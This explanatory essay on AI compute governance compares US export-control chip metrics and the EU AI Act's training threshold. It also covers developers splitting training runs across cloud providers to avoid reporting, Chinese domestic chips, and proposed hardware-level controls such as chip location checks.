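The US government abandoned an earlier measure of computer performance because it rated cheap, widely available computers as equal to specialised supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

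The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept TPP as a criterion and added memory bandwidth. Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It presumes it will refuse the rest. The TPP scores for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the others are calculated from peak speeds.

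| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Ironwood | 36,900 | 7,300 | No |

Exporters must also report each chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the policy sets no limit on it. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter has to list remote users in China and several other countries. The regulations still used TPP in August 2026. According to CustomsMobile, an unofficial copy of the regulations, applicants had to state the total TPP of their shipments.

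The same regulations measure supercomputers differently. The 2022 definition, quoted by KPMG, covers systems with at least 100 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within a certain volume. Reaching the 64-bit limit takes about 1,500 H100s but about 3,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, even though each Rubin is four times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Fewer Rubins might be enough to reach the 32-bit limit, but neither limit measures AI performance well.

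### Counting the operations in a training run

The EU AI Act counts the operations used to train a model, regardless of which machines performed them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s would reach the threshold in 100 days. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic could halve the time or the number of chips, but the number of operations would stay the same. The EU count therefore doesn't depend on precision, while the US score adjusts for it.

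A fixed threshold covers more models as AI companies buy more chips. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that the compute used for notable models had been doubling about every six months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the reporting threshold for US companies' training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that level in early 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is five times that amount and 50 times the EU threshold.

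| Rule | What it measures | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| US export thresholds, 2023 | One chip's peak speed and bits per number, with an adjustment for area | Memory bandwidth, interconnect, number of chips |
| US review policy for China, 2026 | The same score, plus memory bandwidth | No limit on interconnect |
| EU AI Act | Total operations in training | Type of hardware, inference |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Operations in training; a cluster's speed and network | Memory bandwidth, inference |

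Leaving out inference is a serious gap, because most AI computing goes to running models. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. The threshold is also irrelevant once a thief has a model's weights, because the original developer has already done the training and a thief who only runs the model adds no training operations.

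Ansari writes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. It therefore matters whether a company could hide a large training run.

### Splitting a run to avoid notice

A developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees anything unusual. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", a name similar to "structuring", the term for splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

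Renting the chips to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $19 million at $2.70 per H100-hour. A developer who wanted to keep the training secret could split it among ten cloud companies, renting about 290 H100s from each for 100 days. Each rental could pass for an ordinary commercial order. Low-communication training makes this more practical because the groups of chips rarely need to exchange data. Kryś and colleagues add that a developer could delay some exchanges to disguise the pattern.

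Companies could easily have avoided the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 by splitting their chips between data centres. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre that had a fast network and could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 51,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have stayed below the threshold, even if it used them together.

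Splitting a run doesn't reduce the total number of operations, though, so the developer would still have to report the run under the EU act or the order's separate rule for training runs. It also doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, which is why Kryś and colleagues think export controls will remain relevant.

Compute structuring becomes much harder for the largest training runs. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 500 orders as large as the ones in the example. If Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for infrequent exchanges holds at that scale, the run would also need more than three times as much computation. Compute structuring is therefore a much greater threat to a threshold of 10²⁵ than to rules aimed only at the largest models.

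Cloud companies could detect more of these runs if they shared information. Egan and Heim propose that each company count a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data. A customer who used ten companies would stay below every warning level unless the companies combined their counts. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who are trying to hide what they are doing.

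A network of volunteers would be even harder to regulate, because there might be no company to question and no central machine to switch off. Ansari cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that controlling it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. This objection is persuasive for small models, but it applies to frontier training only if volunteer networks grow several thousandfold. No fully decentralised training system existed when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025.

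### Models below the threshold

Developers may not have to hide the training of a capable model, because it can take less computing power than the rules' thresholds. Training DeepSeek-V3, which fits on a Mac Studio, took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, counting only the weights it uses for each token.

A developer could also train a large model above the threshold, keep it private and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below it. This is one of four loopholes that Ansari cites from Pistillo and Villalobos. Another is fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute and is too common for regulators to track.

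Lowering the threshold enough to stop the criminals would also stop legitimate businesses and researchers. Puri compared the computing needed for fraud, disinformation and similar campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, such as transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Each ordinary job needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

Rules based on computing power are meant for new abilities, which usually appear first in the largest models. Sastry and colleagues don't think regulating every use of AI is feasible or desirable. If a frontier model were very good at breaking into computer systems, its developer could detect this and warn defenders before small models caught up. That is a good reason to watch the largest training runs, but defenders might have only a year or two to prepare, and the warning wouldn't help against crimes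 that small models can already assist.

### Countries that make their own chips

Export controls are based on the assumption that a country can't easily replace the chips it is denied. China's LineShine weakens that assumption because it leads the supercomputer ranking without using GPUs. Its LX2 processor would score 7,680 on the US measure, well above the 2023 threshold.

Strict controls may even speed up this work by guaranteeing Chinese chip makers customers at home. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict push the rival country to innovate faster, while weak ones let it keep buying chips through other countries. China may also refuse chips that the United States is willing to sell. David Sacks, a Trump administration official, claimed that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the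 US*), but one American official's claim is limited evidence of Chinese policy.

Making some good chips is easier than making millions of competitive ones. The LX2 is still well behind the H100 at AI work. Experts disagree about how far behind China is. Ansari cites Cheung's account of Chinese designs approaching recent Western ones, but also Belfield's judgement that independence is "years if not decades away". Sastry and colleagues also report the argument that China was seeking independence long before the 2022 controls, so not all of its progress is a reaction to them.

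A country with plenty of electricity can partly compensate for slower chips by using more of them. Export controls can therefore make a large AI programme slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to prevent one. They would do even less to stop a government from running a few copies of a stolen model.

### Controls built into the hardware

Regulators could learn more if chips recorded how people used them. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor computing, check developers' claims or enforce limits, and rates how ready each is for use. Cloud billing records, export controls and physical inspections are available now. Most controls that would be built into chips still need years of research.

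Location checks are among the more practical ways to track chips. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Brass and Aarne estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The checks could reveal that a buyer had moved chips to another continent, but a chip disconnected from the internet wouldn't reply.

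A more ambitious design would count a chip's operations and stop the chip when its licence ran out. Petrie proposes thousands of small security circuits, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100. The chip has room for them, but no working prototype exists, and an attacker who owns the chip can probe it or interfere with its voltage.

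Ansari argues that protection against companies and criminals only needs to make cheating more expensive than complying. A government could defeat the protection on almost any individual chip, so an international agreement would need chips that show signs of tampering when inspectors examine them. Such an agreement would still be hard to reach, because few countries want to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off.

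Another problem with on-chip controls is the time they would take, which Aarne and colleagues estimate at 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread adoption. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, advanced chip making may be less concentrated, and chips already sold would lack the new controls.

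### Do custom chips make oversight easier?

Custom chips are easier to locate than GPUs as long as the companies that design them also keep them. A regulator could learn where millions of TPUs are by asking Google. Custom chips are also less attractive to steal than GPUs. They still depend on the manufacturing bottleneck at TSMC, and the 2023 export rule explicitly covers TPUs and other custom designs.

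However, a company that uses chips it designed itself leaves no sales records for a regulator to check, so the regulator has to rely on the company for both the number of chips and their speed. Owners of Nvidia GPUs can hide information too, but a regulator can compare their reports with Nvidia's sales records.

The growing number of chip designs is a bigger obstacle to built-in controls. Many proposals start from features that Nvidia's H100 already has, such as counters that record its operations and secret keys that identify it. When Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, an agreement with one company could have covered most new AI chips. Now Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would each have to add the same controls to their own designs, and someone would have to check that every version worked.

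Google's decision to sell TPU systems to other companies makes them somewhat harder to track, because they will have more owners. Ironwood exceeds both limits in the 2026 policy for China, so the US government would presumably refuse to license exports there. But a buyer elsewhere could resell the systems or rent them out, as GPU owners do. TPUs will probably remain easier to trace than GPUs as long as their buyers depend on Google for software and support. If Google succeeds in making them as easy to use as Nvidia's chips, they will also become more useful to smugglers and thieves.
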